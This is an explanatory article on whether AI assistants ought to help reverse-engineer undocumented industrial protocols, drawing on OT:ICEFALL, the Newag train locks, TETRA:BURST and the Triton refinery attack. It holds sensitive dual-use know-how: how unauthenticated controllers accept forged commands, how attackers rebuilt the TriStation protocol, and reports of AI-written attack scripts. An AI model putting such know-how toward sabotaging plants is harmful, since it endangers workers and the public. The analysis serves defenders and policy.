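# How AI assistants should handle requests to reverse-engineer undocumented industrial protocols

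## Undocumented industrial protocols and why their secrecy mattered

Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that run physical equipment, such as pumps, valves, breakers and production lines. The machines on an OT network exchange messages according to a protocol, a set of rules for what a message looks like and what the receiver does with it. Some industrial protocols are public standards, but many others belong to a single manufacturer that never published the rules. Anyone outside the company who needs to use such an undocumented protocol has to reverse-engineer it, which means working out its rules by studying products that use it.

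Repair firms, security researchers, and engineers who connect machines from different makers all reverse-engineer undocumented industrial protocols. So do people who want to break into plants. Any of them can now ask an AI assistant for help, and the companies that run the assistants have to decide which requests to meet. Part of the difficulty predates AI, because much industrial equipment has no effective access control, and for decades the obscurity of its protocols gave it some protection.

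### A packaging line without a supplier

A food company might run a fifteen-year-old packaging line with a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that reads sensors and drives machinery. When a light sensor registers a carton, the PLC runs the program an engineer loaded into it, and a motor folds the flaps. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) calls this arrangement a control loop, in which a sensor measures, a controller compares the measurement with a target, and an actuator (a motor, valve or breaker) changes the process.

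The company now buys a labelling machine from a different maker. The labeller needs the carton count and belt speed from the old PLC, and it must be able to stop the belt when the labels run out. The PLC can do all of this, but only through its manufacturer's own protocol. The manufacturer closed six years ago, and there is no manual. The owner could replace the PLC, which means rewriting and retesting its program while the line stands still. Or the owner could hire an integrator, an engineering firm that makes equipment from different suppliers work together, to figure out the protocol and build a small translator between the two machines.

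This packaging line is invented, but its situation is ordinary. NIST puts the life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computers, and adds that support sometimes comes from a single vendor. *Secure by Demand* (2025), a purchasing guide for plant owners from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners in other governments, warns that buyers can be trapped with unsupported equipment after a manufacturer goes out of business. It grants that a proprietary protocol may be more efficient between one maker's own devices, but says this reduces interoperability, the ability of equipment from different makers to work together. It also describes with approval the integrator's remedy, a newer, secure device with a built-in gateway that translates for the old ones. An engineer can build that gateway from the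 documents if the protocol is published, but on the packaging line somebody has to reverse-engineer the protocol first.

### Why the controller accepts the command

Once the integrator knows the protocol's rules, there may be no other barrier. Many PLCs act on any well-formed message without requiring authentication, which is proof of the sender's identity. A correct stop command stops the belt whether it comes from the labeller or from an intruder's laptop on the same network. According to CISA and its partners, most OT networks run on unauthenticated and unencrypted traffic, so an attacker who reaches the network can impersonate any device on it.

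The reasons are mostly historical. According to NIST, early OT systems were isolated and ran proprietary protocols on specialised hardware. Anyone who could send a message was usually inside the plant, so checking their identity would have added little security. Owners later connected their plants to company networks and remote maintenance services but kept the same protocols.

Replacing insecure industrial protocols is slow even where secure alternatives exist. CISA wrote in February 2026 that secure versions had been available for more than two decades, as MeriTalk reported, and it interviewed operators to learn why so few use them. Operators cited money and fear of downtime, according to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Certain protective messages must arrive within three milliseconds,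 and operators doubted that older devices could do the cryptography in time. Others worried that an expired digital certificate would cause a device to drop a safety message. WaterISAC's *CISA Releases “Barriers to Secure OT Communication” Guidance for Owners and Operators* (2026), a notice to water utilities, concludes that industry will be working around these protocols for decades.

Secrecy and missing authentication are separate properties. Some widely used public protocols also lack authentication in their older versions, and a manufacturer does not fix that weakness by keeping a protocol unpublished. Secrecy does mean that an intruder who has already reached the network does not know what to send. If the protocol is also unauthenticated, that ignorance may be the last thing preventing the intruder from controlling the belt.

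### OT:ICEFALL

Security researchers call such equipment "insecure by design". The phrase comes from Project Basecamp, an investigation of industrial controllers by the firm Digital Bond. SecurityWeek's *From Basecamp to Icefall* quotes Digital Bond's founder, Dale Peterson, who wrote in 2013 that most individual flaws in control systems "matter little", because an attacker can use the functions that the designers left open.

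Ten years after Basecamp, in June 2022, the security company Forescout published a follow-up, OT:ICEFALL, with 56 flaws in equipment from ten makers, among them Emerson, Honeywell, Motorola, Omron and Siemens. CISA (2022) issued advisories alongside it. The flaws fall into four groups:

- insecure engineering protocols, the ones that engineers use to program and configure a device
- weak cryptography or broken authentication
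- insecure updates of a device's built-in software
- remote code execution through native functions, meaning that an outsider can run a program on the device by using features the maker supplied

Only nine of the 56 flaws came from protocols with no authentication. Many of the rest came from authentication that did not work, and 38% of the 56 let an attacker obtain passwords or other credentials. When the project ended a year later, Forescout's *OT:ICEFALL* reported 61 flaws affecting more than 100 device models from 13 makers.

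*Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure* (Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari, 2023), the scholarly account, gives slightly different totals. The team examined 45 product families from ten makers and found at least one trivial flaw in every family. They count 53 CVEs, numbered entries in the public catalogue of known flaws, but some of the problems they reported never received a number. When makers disputed a finding, the team accepted the maker's view in fewer than five cases and published over the maker's objection in more than ten.

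Forty-five out of 45 is a striking result, but the sample was not random. The team chose products that were common among Forescout's customers, and Forescout sells the network monitoring that it recommends as part of the remedy. Its estimate of how many devices are affected is also skewed toward its customers. Forescout found close to 30,000 affected devices among the 18 million in its customer database. Few were in oil and gas, probably because many customers in that industry do not share their data. A search of the open internet found more than 5,000 devices, though in principle none should be reachable there.

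Ron Fabela of SynSaber, another industrial security firm, raised a different objection. He argued in Tech Newsday's *Many OT products are ‘insecure by design,’ say researchers* that nobody ever meant these protocols to authenticate anyone, so listing the lack of authentication as a flaw could produce thousands of catalogue entries and tell the industry what it already knew. He seems right about where the weakness came from, but his argument also implies that the 56 flaws are a small sample of a larger problem. Forescout answered that knowing a device is insecure doesn't help an owner much without knowing how, and that problems without a catalogue entry tend to get no attention.

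The study's most useful finding for deciding what an AI assistant should do is how long reverse-engineering took. The researchers needed between one day and two person-weeks for a single proprietary protocol, and five to six person-months for a complex system with several protocols. They were professionals who had the equipment, so a beginner would have needed longer. But Daniel dos Santos, who led the research, told SecurityWeek that criminals can buy the equipment second-hand and go through the same process.

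### The argument over obscurity

Security by obscurity means relying on outsiders not knowing how a system works, instead of on authentication or encryption. The classic case against it dates from 1883, when the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One rule was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured it, as long as the key remained secret. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later put this more bluntly as "the enemy knows the system".

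A leaked key is easier to recover from than a leaked design. The owner can change a key in an afternoon, but changing a design means replacing or reprogramming every copy of the product. An unauthenticated protocol is an extreme case because it has no key. The design is the whole secret and thousands of controllers share it, so after one leak the owner of a fifteen-year-old production line can't recover by changing a key.

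Secrecy also hides flaws from certifiers and owners. Of the product families in OT:ICEFALL, 74% held some form of security certificate. Wetzels and colleagues explain that this could happen because certifiers often test only whether a feature is present. To look inside a proprietary protocol, they would have to reverse-engineer it themselves, which takes time that an audit seldom allows. So a product can pass as authenticated, and be sold with a certificate, when the check takes place only in the engineer's own software and the controller itself would accept anything. Wetzels and colleagues also found a software component inside controllers from many brands whose known flaws the catalogue had tied to a single maker, so owners of the other brands probably didn't know they were affected.

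The case for secrecy is more modest. If owners cannot replace equipment for a decade or more, anything that slows attackers in the meantime has some value. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, described obscure protocols and one-off plant layouts as real obstacles. Attackers in past operations had spent as long as seven months inside a target before acting. Wetzels and colleagues noticed in their own work that the variety of processors and operating systems made reverse engineering more expensive and harder to repeat at scale.

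Forescout itself used secrecy in this way. Tenable noted that it released no technical details of the individual flaws because many would stay unpatched in working plants for a long time. That is easier to defend than a manufacturer's permanent silence, since the manufacturers and CISA had the findings and owners at least knew which products to worry about. Some manufacturers went further, wanting to withhold announcements until a fix was ready because they believed news of an unpatched flaw adds to the risk. Wetzels and colleagues reply that the flaw is in the plant either way. That is true, but they don't account for attackers who would not have found it on their own.

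By Forescout's figures, a simple undocumented protocol delays an attacker by days or weeks, and a complicated family of protocols takes months of labour. An attacker does this work once and can then reuse the knowledge at every site with the same product, so secrecy gives owners of common equipment less protection. A precise attack also requires more than knowledge of the protocol. In an example from Cary and Cebul, an attacker who wants to damage a pipeline must also know which pumps serve which section, how much pressure the pipe can bear and what safety devices are in place. Much of the seven months is spent learning the plant. Someone who only wants to halt a machine needs to know far less about the plant, so the protocol may be most of the obstacle.

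The delay has protected rare equipment most, because an attacker could not reuse the work against many victims. If the practitioners interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) are right, this is also where AI is changing attackers' calculations fastest. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security said that an attack useful against only one target is now worthwhile because it costs "$3 and three minutes with an LLM" (large language model), though the figure is a figure of speech. He also said that defenders can now get custom protections for a system with only twelve copies in the world, which no company would have built a product for. Doc McConnell, a former CISA official, however, said that much of what attackers do in OT "does not require anything particularly novel" and that exposed equipment and weak passwords remain central.

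NIST advises that organisations "should not rely on" obscurity. An unpublished protocol is still useful as one layer of defence among several, because an attacker has to work it out first. But if secrecy is the only defence, it fails completely once someone does, and the owner may never find out.

### Five kinds of help

"Help with an industrial protocol" covers requests that differ a good deal in what they put into a person's hands.

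The mildest form of help is explaining the basics of the field, such as what a PLC is, why old protocols lack authentication, and what a gateway does. Students, managers, journalists and engineers new to a plant all ask for this. An attacker may ask too, but will learn little that NIST does not already publish for free.

An integrator on the packaging line would want more specific help. The integrator has recorded the messages between the company's old PLC and its control panel and wants to know what they mean. Security researchers make the same request, as do defenders, who need to understand normal messages before they can spot abnormal ones. A criminal with a second-hand controller or recordings stolen from a plant might also make it. The work produces a description of the protocol.

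Reading values means using software to get a count, speed or temperature from a controller without changing anything. Maintenance staff want this for fault-finding, and production managers want it for their reports. It is mostly harmless, with two reservations. CISA and its partners note that OT data rarely changes and is valuable to an attacker trying to understand a system. They also advise buyers to ask whether a product stays stable during a security scan, since some do not.

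Sending commands changes the physical process. The integrator also needs to do this, because the labeller has to stop the belt, and a security tester with the owner's permission may need it to show that a weakness is real. A saboteur needs the same ability, and honest users can do damage by accident. NIST gives the example of an operator who types 100 instead of 10 as a target value.

Defeating a protection means getting past a deliberate barrier, such as a password, an encrypted program or a check that allows only the maker's software to run. An owner whose supplier has gone out of business without handing over the password has an honest reason to ask for help. So do independent repairers and researchers who test whether protections work, within limits that copyright law sets in some countries. This is also the help an attacker most needs against equipment that its maker did secure.

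A complete description of a well-secured protocol is not enough to issue commands, because it does not include the key. This follows Kerckhoffs's rule, and it means an assistant could help describe such a protocol fairly freely. If a protocol is unauthenticated, anyone on the network who has the description can issue commands. Notes that tell an integrator how an old panel stops a conveyor belt are, nearly word for word, instructions for stopping it from anywhere on the network. Such knowledge is dual use, and careful wording cannot keep a correct description from working for an attacker as well as a repairer.

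An assistant that refuses every such description leaves the owner of the packaging line without help, and may delay a capable attacker only by the days or weeks the work would otherwise take. An assistant that always helps may give a less capable attacker the skill they lacked. How much it gives them depends on uplift, meaning what a person can do with the assistant's help beyond what public sources and other tools already allow. If secrecy was the only barrier and the answer is the same for everyone, what else about the request or the person making it can an assistant use to decide whether to help?

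## Reverse engineering for repair and for security research: the Newag trains and the TETRA radio standard

Two teams that reverse-engineered closed equipment for legitimate purposes left unusually detailed public records. In Poland, a train workshop hired security researchers to find out why trains it had serviced would not start. In the Netherlands, a security consultancy reverse-engineered the secret encryption of a radio standard that police forces and pipeline operators use. Both teams did their main work before capable AI assistants existed, but a similar team today could ask one the same questions.

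### Trains that would not start

In 2017 the Polish manufacturer Newag delivered eleven Impuls passenger trains to Koleje Dolnośląskie, the regional railway of Lower Silesia. Four years later the railway invited bids for a major inspection of all eleven. Newag bid, but an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), won the contract. This chronology comes from *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), a position paper Newag wrote before it went to court. Newag adds that the railway chose on price alone.

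The contract gave SPS 60 working days per train. Seven months after signing, SPS could not get the trains to run again. BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains* (2023) puts it as "the train was fine, it just wouldn't run". Newag said a "safety system" was blocking the trains, but according to RailTarget no such system appeared in the 20,000 pages of documentation. When SPS coupled a working train to a dead one to tow it out of the workshop, the working train stopped as well.

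In April 2022, SPS asked Newag for an offer to start one of the trains. Newag asked for the train's records, concluded from them that someone had interfered with the software, and wanted the train brought to its factory. SPS denied any interference and asked Newag to send technicians to the workshop instead, because it had applied for a court expert to examine the trains where they stood. Newag emphasizes that SPS only asked for a train to be started and never for a software licence.

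Meanwhile, SPS's contractual penalties for the delay reached 2 million zloty (€462,000), according to Notes from Poland (2023). The railway decided that SPS lacked the skill to service modern trains and sent the trains back to Newag, which charged a further fee and found them working. Then trains that SPS had never worked on began to fail after standing in sheds, and people in the industry started to suspect the software. SPS hired Dragon Sector, a team of Polish researchers who compete in hacking contests.

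The researchers copied the software from the trains' control computers and decompiled it, turning machine code back into something a person can read. They reported code that immobilised a train under conditions suggesting that a competitor was servicing it. One condition was a long standstill (ten days in Notes from Poland's account, 21 in a later one), which explained the trains that had failed in their sheds. Another was a position inside the grounds of SPS or another independent workshop. A third was the date, with one train locking itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocking itself on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021.

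Woźniak, who openly takes the researchers' side in *Newag admits*, reports that Poland's national computer emergency response team considered their conclusions trustworthy. Decompiled code is good evidence of which conditions stop a train, but weaker evidence of who put them there and why. The researchers inferred this from the pattern, although the pattern is hard to explain innocently.

Dragon Sector got trains moving by changing stored settings, without modifying the control program. A modified program would have needed a new safety certification before the train could legally carry passengers. Unlocking the train with the calendar lock would have required modifying the program, so the team left it unrepaired.

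### Newag's objections

Newag denies building in anything to cause breakdowns or shut out competing workshops. It also argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and every breakdown hurts the reliability figures that help sell new trains. But 5% still comes to about €28 million a year, since Newag's accounts for 2025 (Newag, 2026) list exports of €52.2 million as 9.3% of revenue, which puts total revenue near €560 million. Unlocking trains was also lucrative. *We've not been trained for this* (q3k, December 2024), the researchers' own account, reports that train operators told a parliamentary group they had paid Newag more than €20,000 to unlock a single train, which took it ten minutes.

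Newag's safety argument is better than its argument about motive. A train's control software is part of its safety system, and European rail standards require operators to document and verify changes to that software. Newag holds that any unauthorised interference endangers passengers. 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked* reported the company's demand that every affected train leave service until the holder of the software licence has checked it. An outsider who works out the purpose of a setting from decompiled code may be right about the lock and still not know what else depends on that setting. Dragon Sector evidently took this concern seriously, since it did not change the program on the train with the calendar lock. Still, Newag could fairly reply that a wrong setting can be dangerous too.

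Newag also questions whether SPS was fit to do the work. It says the workshop had earlier fitted wheels that did not match a train's technical documentation, and brake discs that a court found to breach safety requirements. These are a competitor's allegations, and they have no bearing on whether the trains contained locks. But they matter to anyone deciding whether to help a workshop alter a passenger train, because a workshop with a grievance against the manufacturer may still not be competent to do the work.

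Newag's objection to publicity is the one most relevant to other cases. Newag says the researchers' public talks amounted to instructions for hacking trains, and that other manufacturers use the same controllers. Its staff met officers of Polish military counterintelligence in April 2023, and the next day the officers received figures on how many trains made by Stadler, a Swiss manufacturer, were running in Poland with those controllers. The knowledge SPS bought to finish one maintenance contract therefore also applied to fleets whose owners had not asked for the research. In March 2023, Newag had proposed countermeasures to the rail regulator, including a one-time integrity check of every train's control system and seals on service connectors, but it says nobody adopted them.

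Newag's account of the locks has changed over time. In December 2023 the company suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In April 2024 its spokesman told Woźniak that the source code contained no such function, and passed on a "theory" that the hackers' own changes had made the trains "go crazy". Newag then contradicted that theory by stating in its lawsuit that the researchers had installed no modified software.

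### The lawsuits and investigations

Newag sued in 2024 in the District Court in Warsaw. Krechetov and Savenkova (2024), in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*, describe the suit as a claim for defamation and copyright infringement, while the researchers say it concerns copyright and unfair competition. At the first hearing, on 28 August 2024, Newag was seeking almost six million zloty (about €1.4 million) from SPS and the researchers. The judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public.

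Newag had a legal reason to concede that the researchers left the program unmodified. The European Union's highest court has held that a lawful purchaser may decompile a program to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Newag argues that the researchers corrected no error in the program and so had no need to decompile it. Woźniak answers that nobody could have known which setting to change without understanding the program. Newag also argues that neither the railway nor SPS ever held a licence for the control software, so neither was a lawful purchaser.

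Public authorities have also responded differently. SPS complained to the Polish competition authority in July 2022 and gave it a report with the workshop locations. Newag's chronology says in one place that the authority ultimately found no irregularities, and in another that it declined to open a case because the dispute belonged to civil law, which is a decision about jurisdiction. Rollingstock World reported that competition and law enforcement authorities took up the matter after the press coverage of December 2023. A year later the researchers counted six official investigations, two of them criminal, and said other operators had come forward with new cases.

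As of early December 2026, no judgment in the Warsaw litigation or outcome of the criminal investigations appears to be public. Newag's 2025 accounts, dated 24 April 2026, list only old land disputes in their note on court cases. This omission does not show that the suit has ended, because six million zloty is about half a percent of the group's equity and the company may have thought the case too small to list. In January 2026 Newag signed a 311 million zloty order for seven trains for the Małopolska region. The order includes maintenance up to a level above the one SPS had contracted to perform. An operator with such a contract has less reason to hire an independent workshop and less chance of finding out what the software does.

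### How the train request would have looked

If an engineer at SPS had given an AI assistant the decompiled software in the spring of 2022 and asked why the train would not start, the assistant would have seen code taken from a passenger train's controls without the manufacturer's permission. It might have learned that Newag called the blockage a safety system. Later it might have seen a photograph of the driver's display, which on some trains showed a copyright infringement warning. The job as a whole falls under defeating a protection, one of the five kinds of help.

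Most of the facts in SPS's favour were recorded in documents that an assistant would not have seen. The railway owned the trains, and SPS held them under a maintenance contract. SPS also had a contract with Dragon Sector and letters asking Newag for help. An assistant could have asked about all of this, though it could not easily have checked the answers. Even complete documents would not have included a software licence, because the railway had hired SPS to inspect trains and had no licence to pass on. Dragon Sector also examined other operators' trains, which permission from Lower Silesia did not cover.

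The work had two stages with different risks. The first was to explain which conditions stopped the train. This did not set any train in motion, and it produced a report that a competition authority and a national response team could judge for themselves. The second was to change the settings, which returned a train to passenger service. When the engineers started, neither they nor anyone advising them could tell whether the blockage was a commercial lock or a real safety function without reading the code. An assistant that refused to help read it because the blockage might protect passengers would have left SPS just as ignorant and still under pressure to get the trains running.

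The team also departed from the usual practice of coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the manufacturer about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed time for repair. That practice makes little sense when the researcher believes the manufacturer added the flaw on purpose. SPS went to the competition authority instead, and Dragon Sector informed the government in May 2023, about seven months before the story reached the press. The team then explained its methods at conferences. Newag's complaint about the conference talks has some merit, because operators of other trains with the same controllers had no say in the timing.

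### A radio standard with secret encryption

TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio) is a standard for two-way radio that the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) issued in 1995. It is now the most widely used police radio system, according to Critical Comms' *Midnight Blue discovers more TETRA vulnerabilities*, and armies, emergency services and transport companies use it too. Chaos Computer Club's *The WHY, the How, the What. An assessment of TETRA End-to-end*, a summary of a talk by the researchers, also lists remote control of pipelines and of electric and water utilities among TETRA's uses. On such a network, encryption may be the only thing preventing an outsider with a transmitter from sending commands to equipment such as pumps.

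Unlike the unauthenticated protocols in OT:ICEFALL, TETRA had keys and ciphers from the start. ETSI published much of the standard but, contrary to Kerckhoffs's principle, kept the encryption algorithms secret for nearly three decades, so the people who relied on them could not have them checked.

Carlo Meijer, Wouter Bokslag and Jos Wetzels of Midnight Blue, a Dutch security consultancy, reverse-engineered the algorithms. Wetzels is also the first author of the scholarly account of OT:ICEFALL. Crypto Museum's *Midnight Blue* reports that the research took two and a half years, compared with the days or weeks that Forescout's team spent on a simple protocol. Adding real protections to a secret design evidently delays reverse engineering much longer than secrecy alone.

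In July 2023 Midnight Blue announced five vulnerabilities under the name TETRA:BURST and rated two of them critical. The most contentious was in TEA1, one of the standard's encryption algorithms, which the firm said contained a deliberate backdoor. Critical Comms' *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released* reported the firm's warning that an attacker could use the weakness to send harmful commands to industrial machines.

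### Nineteen months between report and publication

In December 2021, Midnight Blue first reported its findings to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a government body that can warn manufacturers and network operators in confidence. The findings became public about nineteen months later, on 24 July 2023. The NCSC's guidelines allow six months for flaws in hardware and embedded systems.

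NLnet (2023), a Dutch foundation that funded the research, gives three reasons for the delay: TETRA networks serve critical functions, the flaws were hard to fix, and the many vendors and users were hard to find. They were hard to find partly because ETSI writes the specification but many companies build the radios, and thousands of organisations may run them. This also means that no single manufacturer can send an update to everyone. Some flaws had software patches, but for others the only remedy was an extra security measure that each operator had to arrange.

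Midnight Blue left the technical details out of its July announcement and held them until 9 August. By then, the NCSC had given the mitigations to the operators and vendors it could reach. The firm later published the secret algorithms so other specialists could examine them. Industrial Cyber's *Midnight Blue reveals TETRA:BURST zero-day vulnerabilities, exposing TETRA radio communications* describes the long process as a search for a compromise with industry and equipment owners.

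For nineteen months, most TEA1 users kept trusting an algorithm that a few companies and agencies knew was weak. When Midnight Blue published the details, operators that had not yet switched lost whatever protection the secrecy still gave them, because attackers no longer had to repeat years of work. The delay reduced the number of such operators but left most users uninformed for longer. That seems a reasonable trade because operators replace radio equipment slowly, although outsiders cannot say how many networks were still exposed in August 2023.

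### ETSI's reply and what happened next

ETSI (2023) responded on the day of the announcement, together with TCCA, the trade association for critical communications. They acknowledged "general areas for improvement" in the protocol and weaknesses in TEA1. They said some of the problems could be addressed by software patches or by moving to three new algorithms that ETSI had released in October 2022, well before the flaws became public. For TEA1, they pointed to end-to-end encryption, an optional second layer that only a message's recipient can remove. They also said they knew of no attacks on working networks.

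That last assurance is weaker than it sounds, because someone who records radio traffic and decrypts it at home leaves no trace on the network for operators to notice. An attacker who injected commands would be easier to detect.

Critical Communications Today's *ETSI and TCCA* reports that the two bodies also rejected the word "backdoor". They have a point, since the word usually suggests a hidden entrance built for someone in particular. NLnet's account says that TEA1 was meant for commercial use and restricted exports, which is a more ordinary reason for a weak cipher. There is little dispute that the cipher was weakened. In *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"*, the journalist Kim Zetter asks ETSI's Brian Murgatroyd why his standards group did it, and notes in the introduction that users around the world had assumed the technology was secure. Whatever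 the flaw is called, a water utility that bought TEA1 radios got less protection than it believed, and the secrecy of the algorithm kept it from finding out.

Later in 2023, ETSI announced plans to publish its algorithms. iTnews' *Researchers poke further holes in TETRA encrypted wireless comms* describes this as the end of a "security by obscurity" strategy. Midnight Blue had already made the old algorithms public, so publishing those would reveal little. The change matters more for the newer algorithms, which outside specialists can now examine before operators have depended on them for thirty years.

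Midnight Blue next examined the end-to-end layer, which ETSI had offered as a remedy for TEA1 and which was still largely unexamined. In August 2025 the firm published six further vulnerabilities. The Stack reported that four were critical and that together the six could let an attacker break encryption, replay old calls and insert false voice messages or data. Schneier's *Encryption Backdoor in Military/Police Radios* quotes reporting that one ETSI-endorsed end-to-end product had a weakness similar to the one in TEA1. Some operators who followed the 2023 advice may therefore have paid for an expensive extra layer with a similar weakness.

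Other end-to-end products may not share these faults, because makers' implementations differ. The severity ratings are Midnight Blue's own, and a security consultancy benefits from dramatic findings. But nobody had publicly tested the remedy when ETSI recommended it, and the first team to do so found serious faults. ETSI's best argument for secrecy had been that disclosure would help attackers, but by 2025 it was clear that secrecy had also left ETSI's own customers unable to judge its advice.

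### How the TETRA request would have looked

A request from Midnight Blue would have alarmed an assistant more than one from SPS would. The researchers wanted to extract a secret cipher that protected police and military radio and look for ways to break it. They had no maintenance contract, and ETSI had not authorised the work. According to the reporting that Schneier quotes, ETSI had refused for decades to let anyone examine the algorithms. NLnet's funding showed that a reputable organisation had reviewed and approved the project, but a foundation cannot give permission on behalf of the police forces and utilities that use the radios.

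Ownership would not have helped much as a test either. A rule that an assistant should help only with equipment its user owns, or has the owner's permission to examine, would allow much of the train work. For TETRA, the results would be odd. The rule would permit research on a radio the user owns, even though the findings apply to every network that uses the same cipher, including those of thousands of other people. It would forbid an unauthorized test on a single live network, which would affect far fewer people.

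The best evidence of Midnight Blue's good faith is how it disclosed the results. It went to the NCSC, waited more than three times as long as the guidelines required and held its technical details until operators had received the mitigations. Almost none of this evidence existed when the researchers began, when they would have needed the most help. An assistant could have asked what they planned to do with any flaws they found, but a fraud could have given the same answer. Once the NCSC, a government agency, had the report, it could at least have confirmed who they were.

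The research took three specialists two and a half years. That much work would have stopped most criminals, but not an intelligence service, which might have had the algorithms already. An assistant that cut the work to a few weeks would have let Midnight Blue warn the utilities sooner, but it would also have put the same research within reach of people who had no intention of telling the NCSC.

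## Attacks through reverse-engineered protocols: Triton and Siemens S7

Attackers reverse-engineer industrial protocols too. In 2017, intruders in a Saudi petrochemical plant reached its safety controllers through a protocol that the manufacturer had never published, so they had to work it out for themselves. In August 2026, five US government agencies warned that unidentified hackers were using AI to write attack scripts for Siemens controllers. These hackers could download a free library of ready-made code because outside developers had worked out the Siemens protocol years before.

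### Two shutdowns at a refinery

A refinery has one set of controllers to run the process and another, called the safety instrumented system, to detect dangerous conditions and shut the plant down. Nozomi Networks, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, describes the safety system as the last automated defence against explosions and fires. Attackers used malware called Triton, or Trisis, to try to take over Triconex, a safety system made by Schneider Electric.

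Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The intruders entered the office network of the Petro Rabigh refinery by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall. On 2 June they accidentally shut down one safety controller, and the refinery stopped. Engineers blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the plant after a week, so the intruders kept their access for another two months. On 4 August they set off the malware, and six safety controllers shut the refinery down again for ten days. The laboratory estimates the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for ten days at a large refinery. The attack caused no physical damage.

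For the attackers, both shutdowns were failures. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, the conspirators designed Triton to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, so that they could damage the refinery and injure people nearby. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut down the plant. Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* explains that the controllers oversaw burners and sulphur recovery, where a malfunction could have released toxic gas.

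In March 2022 the Department of Justice unsealed charges against Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute affiliated with the Russian Ministry of Defence. Two of the three counts carry up to 20 years in prison and the third up to five, and the State Department offered $10 million for information leading to an arrest or to other conspirators. The charges are allegations, and the indictment does not name the refinery, but Hart Energy noted that the British government had placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier reports had identified it as Petro Rabigh. Prosecutors also allege that in 2018 the group studied similar refineries in the United States and tried and failed to break into the company that owned them.

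According to the charges, Gladkikh's department stated publicly that it researched threats to critical infrastructure, which implied that its work was defensive. This matters for any rule based on a user's employer, because Midnight Blue could have described its TETRA research in much the same words. If an AI assistant had existed in 2016 and had asked someone in that department about their job, the person could have truthfully named their employer and given a believable purpose.

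### How much work the protocol took

Engineers configure Triconex controllers through a protocol called TriStation. In June 2018 researchers at the security firm FireEye reported evidence that the attackers had reverse-engineered it. Dark Reading's *FireEye Finds New Clues in TRITON/TRISIS Attack* quotes one of them, Steve Miller, who found that the malware's version of the protocol borrowed from Schneider's engineering software and contained typing errors. Reid Wightman of Dragos, an industrial security firm, thought the attackers had probably studied that software, which was on sale online, and tested their work on a real controller. Their version covered only what the attack required.

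How long this took them does not appear to be public, and the people who studied the malware disagreed about how hard it was. Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, said that only someone with "incredible resources" could have carried out the attack. To measure the difficulty, Nozomi Networks had two researchers, a recent graduate and a malware analyst with eight years' experience, recreate the conditions for creating Triton. They spent roughly $5,000 to $10,000 on equipment from sites such as eBay and Alibaba, and learned most from talking to operations and security staff at industrial companies. In an August 2018 demonstration, they connected a controller to a compressor and a balloon and used Triton's capabilities to inflate the balloon until it burst. Nozomi concluded that creating the malware had not required a state's resources.

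Each company had a commercial reason for its view. An exceptional attacker makes Schneider's product look less weak, while an attack that many groups could copy helps Nozomi sell monitoring. They were also describing different things, since Nozomi was estimating what it took to build the malware and Kling was talking about the whole attack. According to the indictment, as Dark Reading reports it, the intruders spent four months on the refinery, stealing passwords and studying its records, and came back after the second shutdown to find out how the company had responded. Schneider also found that the attackers had exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller's built-in software. The attackers needed to know the protocol, but that was only part of what the attack required.

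Nozomi's figures also leave out some of the original work, because its team had a copy of the malware, which contained a partial, working implementation of the protocol. Miller also started from the malware. He said he was no expert in industrial control systems, yet he came to understand TriStation in about six weeks. According to Netresec's *Reverse Engineering Proprietary ICS Protocols*, a 2018 account of his work, he had no recordings of real TriStation traffic and found only one message, printed in an academic paper. His six weeks are therefore a better guide to how fast knowledge spreads after an attack than to how long the attackers took. Forescout's estimate for professionals with the equipment, from a day to several months depending on the system, is probably closer to the attackers' position.

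TriStation's secrecy may have helped save the refinery. Miller said the attackers "didn't know enough" about what parts of the protocol code were for, and with a manual they might have made fewer mistakes. But the evidence for this is thin. According to Idaho National Laboratory, the August shutdown began when the controllers' redundant processors failed a check on their program code. That check would have been there even if Schneider had published every detail of TriStation, and outsiders can't tell whether better-informed attackers would have passed it.

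If a lack of knowledge stopped the Triton attackers, the most dangerous help an assistant could have given them was to explain why their almost finished program kept tripping a safety controller. A maintenance engineer whose plant keeps shutting down for no visible reason would ask nearly the same question.

### What defenders did with TriStation

When Miller began, TriStation had no public specification, and no free tool could decode its messages. Erik Hjelmvik, who wrote the Netresec account, had spent years urging plant owners to record the traffic on their control networks. Some replied that recording was pointless because the protocol was proprietary. The secrecy discouraged owners from keeping evidence that investigators would want after an attack, but did nothing to hinder intruders who had already worked out the protocol.

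Defenders caught up within about a year. Miller wrote a program that translates TriStation messages into readable form. In July 2018, Nozomi released a fuller one that also recognises Triton. It later released a decoy that imitates a Triconex controller and records whatever an intruder sends it. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, wrote rules that raise an alarm when an unauthorised computer contacts the controller or when Triton's own commands appear. Nozomi's team also found a weakness the attackers had not used in older versions of the engineering software.

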